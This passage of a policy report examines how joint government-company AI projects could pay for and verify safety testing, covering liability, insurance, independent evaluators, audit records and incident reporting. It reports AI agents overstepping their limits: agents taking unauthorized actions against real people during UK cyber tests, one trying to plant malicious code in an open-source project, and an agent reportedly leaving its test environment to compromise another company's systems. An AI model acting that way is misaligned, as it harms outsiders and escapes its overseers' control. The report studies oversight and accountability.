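If the partners require insurance, they should split the premium in the same ratio as the safety costs. If the government paid 80% of the safety work but none of the premium, the company would have a reason to buy too much safety work to save on insurance. If the government paid 80% of both, the company would choose the best level of safety work. The safety work and premium would together cost $4 million, of which the company would pay $0.8 million.

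*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) argues that when insurers can't observe how careful companies are, requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets may be better than requiring them to buy insurance. But an asset requirement also excludes some companies that should take part. A $200 million minimum would exclude most startups, including those whose projects were worth the $4 million cost of safety work and expected harm.

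When the company is a subsidiary, the simplest remedy is a guarantee from its parent company. The parent promises to pay what the subsidiary can't, which gives the parent a reason to make sure the subsidiary tests the model. This depends on the parent having both money and control over the subsidiary. A cloud provider that donates computing credits to an independent startup may have the money but no say in how the startup tests its model. Asking the provider to guarantee the startup's liabilities could end the donation without making the model safer.

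Under a public backstop, the government would compensate victims for losses beyond what the company or its insurer could pay. That protects the victims, but the company still has only $5 million to lose. A backstop should therefore come with a required minimum of safety work. If the company skipped the work, the government could still pay the victims and then try to recover the money from the company. Under the current templates, the company protects the government instead. Changing that would probably require authority from Congress.

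*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that AI developers could choose to meet a higher safety standard set by a government-authorized private body. In return, the law would protect them from injury and property lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would be worth far more to a large company than to one with only $5 million to lose. It would also leave victims of misuse without a defendant who could afford to pay, unless the government provided another source of compensation.

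For a startup, the most reliable choice is probably a contractual minimum for testing, paid for mostly by the government, with insurance against security failures if it is available at a reasonable price. Liability alone gives a startup too little reason to act. A subsidiary of a large company should need less public money, because its parent can give a guarantee.

### When public testing affects outsiders

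Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cyber abilities of several companies' models. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A project maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

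Outsiders still had to spend time on the incident. The maintainer had to deal with the agent's requests, and GitHub, which hosts the project, helped remove what the agent had left behind. AISI contacted the people and organizations affected and planned an outside review. AISI's report doesn't mention compensation.

If the code had caused damage, several parties might have shared the blame. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and their safeguards against cyber misuse were switched off for the tests. *AI liability enters the real world*, a commentary by the law firm Penningtons, argues that such cases will usually turn on which party in the chain is liable, rather than whether anyone is. The institute seems the first party to consider, because it designed the test and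 could have restricted the agents' access. But the law often limits when people can sue a government, so the institute may not be the easiest party to hold responsible, even though it had the most control.

The Genesis templates don't deal with this situation directly. If a national laboratory ran a similar test on a project's model and an outsider sued the government, the company's broad indemnity could apply because the claim resulted from the project. The company could argue that the laboratory was negligent, but it would have to show that the laboratory's staff were government agents. It might have to pay a claim over a test that it didn't design or run.

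The partners could avoid this with a separate clause on testing. The party that controls the test environment would be liable for harm to outsiders, unless the other party had hidden a known danger. The clause should also assign the cost of prevention. After the incident, AISI began adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to its cyber tests, and a laboratory would need money for similar measures.

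Making the laboratory pay for all harm could discourage useful tests. AISI had allowed the models internet access to measure what they could really do. A laboratory that feared a large claim might run only easy tests in a sealed environment and miss dangerous behavior. A small private evaluator might have too few assets to fear a large claim, and so take too little care. A public backstop makes more sense for tests like AISI's than for a company's commercial product, because the public receives most of the benefit. The tester could pay the first part of any loss to give it a reason to be careful.

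Outsiders also need to know when a test has affected them. In a separate case that Penningtons describes, an agent that OpenAI was testing reportedly left its controlled environment and compromised systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins wrote that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident, and called the law on disclosure "deeply inadequate". The Genesis data use agreement doesn't require partners to report incidents to outsiders either. Partners can add a duty to notify anyone their tests may have harmed, and include the costs of finding those people in the incident response budget.

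## Paying for independent testing and checking that safety work was done

The red-teaming clause in the Department of Energy's sample data use agreement assigns the testing to the parties, so the organizations that built the model also test it. The clause also covers models that could help someone make a chemical weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The data use agreement, the Bridge Agreement and the milestone version of the funding agreement don't name anyone to pay for the testing or require an independent tester. The testing must follow "the NIST standard applicable for the project", but the partners have to work out which standard that is.

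Both partners have reasons to hope for a good result, since the company gets paid when the department accepts the model and the laboratory wants its project to succeed. An independent tester wouldn't share those reasons, but someone has to choose and pay the tester. The company can hire the tester, a public body can test the model for free, several companies can pool their money, or government and industry can jointly fund a separate institute.

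### The company hires the tester

Hiring a tester is usually the quickest choice, because the company controls access to the model and can sign a contract without waiting for anyone else. The White House has also asked the largest developers to do this. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. They made the promise voluntarily, and it includes no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies have until January 31 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor who starts in December may have no company standard to check those controls against.

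The deadlines build on a commitment the companies signed in September. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes that approach as self-regulatory.

A tester that depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an evaluator earns $75,000 for testing each of a project's three releases. During the first test, it finds a fault that would delay the release by six weeks. If it thinks reporting the fault creates a 50% chance of losing the other two contracts, the expected cost of reporting is $75,000, as much as it earned from the first test.

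*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. The paper also warns about evaluators who own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one later. The partners can weaken these incentives by letting the laboratory choose the evaluator, hiring it for all three releases at once, and paying the full fee whatever it finds.

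Who sees the results also matters. In early 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, authorized Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. Developers could have their models tested once and choose whether to share the results with the institute, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. If ten developers took the test and the three with the worst results kept them private, the government would see only the seven better results. Scale AI's main business is supplying training data for AI, so some of the developers it tested could also have been its customers.

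Two leading developers have since given outside evaluators stronger publication rights. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

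Anthropic likened the METR staff to examiners who work inside a bank. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who would examine them. The right to ask for a delay could also matter a great deal if it keeps a finding private until after the model's release. A joint project that copies these terms should limit how long a delay can last and let someone outside the company settle disputes over redactions.

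### Free testing by a public body

The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In May 2026, it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

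The new agreements let the center test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains that developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. This helps testers find dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfill it. The center probably pays its own staff while each company pays to prepare its models, but this is an inference, because public accounts of the agreements focus on access.

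A public tester doesn't lose income when it reports a fault, but it can come under political pressure. By October the government had renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three senior officials at the center to report to the national cyber director and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In November, the Associated Press said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

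This would be a particular problem for a Genesis project. The sample funding agreements describe Kratsios's office and the Department of Energy as the mission's two leaders. If the center tested a Genesis model, its senior officials could be reporting to one of the model's sponsors.

Outsiders also have less to check than they used to. In November 2024, the institute and its UK counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two years later the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer could therefore cite a government test without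 the public knowing what the test covered or how the model performed.

### Does free testing replace a company's own?

In theory, a company cuts its own testing when public testing is a close substitute for it. Nobody appears to have measured whether this has happened under the center's agreements.

The available evidence is mostly companies' own statements. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it regularly does many kinds of testing itself, but that tests for national security risks need expertise that only governments have. If so, the center's work mostly adds to Microsoft's testing rather than replacing it. But Microsoft has an interest in presenting its efforts favorably, and the statement gives no figures for its spending before or after the agreement.

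The center is probably too small to replace companies' own safety work entirely. ABC News called it "tiny", and it has agreements with at least five of the world's largest AI developers. A company could still cut back on its own work in the few areas the center covers.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed their agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in 2026. If all five disclosed how many hours they spent testing each model, researchers could see whether the hours fell after May 2026 at the three companies that signed later, compared with the other two. Five companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and several changed their safety policies in the same year for other reasons.

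A Genesis project could gather better evidence by asking the company for a written testing plan that lists hours and costs before the laboratory offers free tests. If the company's final plan is smaller, the partners can check whether the laboratory's work covers what the company dropped.

### Companies pool their money

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay evaluators itself. Each leading developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $9.5 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, move evaluators between companies after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

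In the earlier example, the evaluator would then have little reason to hide the fault, because the company couldn't cancel the evaluator's next two contracts. The contributing companies could still influence the fund as a group. If their payments are voluntary, they can threaten to leave when the fund's evaluators become too demanding. They might also press for easy eligibility rules for evaluators, since every contributor benefits from a lenient one.

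The formula would also treat companies unequally, because a developer that rents its computers has little capital spending even if it trains equally powerful models. Anthropic reportedly spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on short-term computing. At that rate, it would owe $10 million a year on this spending if the formula counted rent, but might owe nothing under a strict definition of capital spending.

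For a small joint project, 0.05% is far too little. It would raise $6,000 from the illustrative $12 million project, whose budget includes $225,000 for outside evaluation. The Department of Energy could instead take 2% of each Genesis award and choose the evaluators itself. That would raise about $5.9 million from the $293.76 million it offered in its first call, enough for 78 evaluations at $75,000 each. The mission had 297 projects by October, so the department would have to reserve these evaluations for the riskiest quarter. It would also need to prevent the officials responsible for the projects' success from choosing the evaluators.

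NIST's AI safety consortium is an example of pooling, although its members mostly pool expertise. More than 200 organizations joined when it started in February 2024. They take part under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), so NIST can't pay them. The consortium works on shared guidance and test methods that any developer can use. Developers can help write tests they will later face, so the consortium needs enough members from universities and civil society to notice if a test becomes too easy.

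### Government and industry fund a separate institute

The Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit, has studied the effects of air pollution since 1980. For most of its history, the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers have each provided about half of its core funding. One committee of scientists oversees the studies and another reviews the results. The institute publishes its findings whether or not its funders like them.

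This arrangement is useful when the two sides don't trust each other's research. In the 1990s, industry groups questioned two large American studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute arranged for independent researchers to reanalyze the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings. Neither the regulator nor the companies could easily dismiss that result as the other side's work.

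Equal funding doesn't remove the risk to independence, because either side can threaten to withdraw half of the money. Paying several years of funding in advance would weaken that threat. An AI institute would also have to work much faster than one that studies air pollution, because a joint project may need an answer within weeks of finishing a model, while an air pollution study can take years.

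The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a jointly funded research programme it launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. Its backers include the Canadian government, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The project gives grants to researchers who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, which benefits many people beyond its funders. It doesn't check whether a particular model is safe to release, so a company that contributes to it still needs a tester for its own models.

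A shared pool run by officials outside the project seems the best choice for outside evaluation of most Genesis projects. A new institute would take too long to set up for a nine-month project, and the federal testing center may not publish what it finds. If a company has to hire its own evaluator, the partners should at least prevent it from choosing the evaluator or controlling publication.

### Records that show what the money bought

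The partners need records of the money spent, the tests, the repairs and the decisions that followed, because a receipt for red-teaming doesn't prove that anyone searched hard for faults.

Genesis teams must compare their approved budget with their actual costs, in a self-assessment during Phase I or an annual report during Phase II. If costs are shared, they also report what the department and the company each paid. The sample instructions don't require a separate figure for safety, but the partners can add one by tracking evaluation, red-teaming, security and monitoring under separate accounting codes from the first day.

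The company's total hours of safety testing matter as well as the hours charged to the project. Suppose its staff spent 1,000 hours a quarter on red-teaming before the project. They then charge 400 hours to the project, while the company's total rises to only 1,100. The project got 400 hours of work, but the company took 300 of those hours away from testing its other models.

The data use agreement requires logs that include data histories, model versions, training settings and random seeds, in enough detail to reproduce results. For red-teaming, the partners should also record each attack, the time spent on it, the exact model version and the outcome. An auditor can then check whether the team tested the version that the partners released.

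A second red team can help the partners estimate how many serious faults remain undiscovered. Suppose the first team found 12. A second team, working without the first team's list, finds 10, including 6 that are on that list. The first team therefore found 60% of the faults that the second team found. If it also found 60% of all serious faults, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain undiscovered.

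Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by catching, marking and releasing some of them. For AI models, the estimate is probably too low because both teams tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones.

**Repairs and release decisions.** Each serious finding needs an entry that records the repair, the result of the retest and, if the fault remains, who accepted the risk. The optional safety plan attached to the data use agreement has a place for conditions that a model must meet before release. The partners should write those conditions before testing begins, so that the results don't influence them. They can later check whether a bad result changed anything, such as the release date, the safeguards or who got access.

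Under the milestone agreement, the company can't complete the model milestone until it has signed a certificate stating that it has the rights to all the data and software in the model. The agreement requires no such certificate for safety testing. The partners could add one listing the version tested, who tested it, how many hours they spent, and any serious faults that remain.

**Audit rights.** The department's agreements officer, its inspector general and the head of GAO have unrestricted access to the company's records of the project, during business hours and after written notice. The company must keep most of these records for three years after the final report. The department can also bring in people from outside the government to help with oversight if they sign conflict-of-interest and confidentiality agreements, so it could apparently send an independent red-teaming expert to inspect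 the logs without changing the contract.

The laboratory has weaker rights under the data use agreement. It can get the results of agreed test suites on "reasonable request", but the agreement doesn't give it general access to the company's records. The partners can add that access and extend the three-year limit for models that people will use for longer than three years.

Employees are another source of information. The company can't use confidentiality agreements to stop its staff or contractors from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. It must also preserve their existing legal rights to report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A red-teamer who learns that the company charged the project for tests that never took place can go to the department's inspector general.

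### Incidents that nobody has to report

The company must tell the department about serious problems as soon as possible. Most of the examples in the sample agreement are physical or environmental: a death, an injury that puts someone in the hospital, a violation of an environmental permit, a failure of a hazard control system, or more than $50,000 of damage to government equipment. The company must also report events likely to cause a significant delay or cost increase, and anything that could attract a lot of media attention.

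The examples don't include a model that gives a user instructions for making a pathogen. The company would probably have to report such a failure if journalists were likely to hear of it or if fixing it would delay the project. Otherwise, it could argue that it had nothing to report. The partners' duty to tell each other about security incidents may not cover this either, because using prompts to get past a model's safeguards may not count as a security incident.

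The partners can fix this with a short list of AI incidents that the company must report to both the laboratory and the department. The list could cover theft of the weights, dangerous answers given to real users, unauthorized actions by an AI agent, and the release of an untested version.

### Warning signs and how often to check

The signs in this table are reasons to ask for more records, since each can have an innocent explanation.

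| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| All the safety work comes just before release | The model was late | Whether the schedule still has time for repairs and retesting |
| "New" tests match ones the company already used | Old tests allow comparison with earlier models | The dates in the test logs, and whether the company charged for designing them |
| The red team found no serious faults | The model is safe | Hours worked, attacks tried and a second team's results |
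| Findings disappear from the list without a retest | They were false alarms | Who removed them and why |
| The company replaces its evaluator after a bad report | It had already planned to rotate evaluators | The date of the decision |
| Safety specialists leave the project | They finished their work | The list of project staff that the company must update every year |

The department can't examine every project closely, but it can check some at random and concentrate on those with several warning signs. The number of checks it needs depends on what a company would lose if caught. Suppose a company with a fixed payment could save $80,000 by skipping a round of red-teaming, and a check would always reveal this. If the department checks one project in ten, skipping the work saves the company money on average unless getting caught would cost it at least $800,000.

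That is more than a whole Phase I award of $500,000 to $750,000. If the department checked one project in four, a loss of $320,000 would be enough, and the department could impose much of that by withholding payments. It therefore has to check small projects more often, because the penalty for them can't be large.
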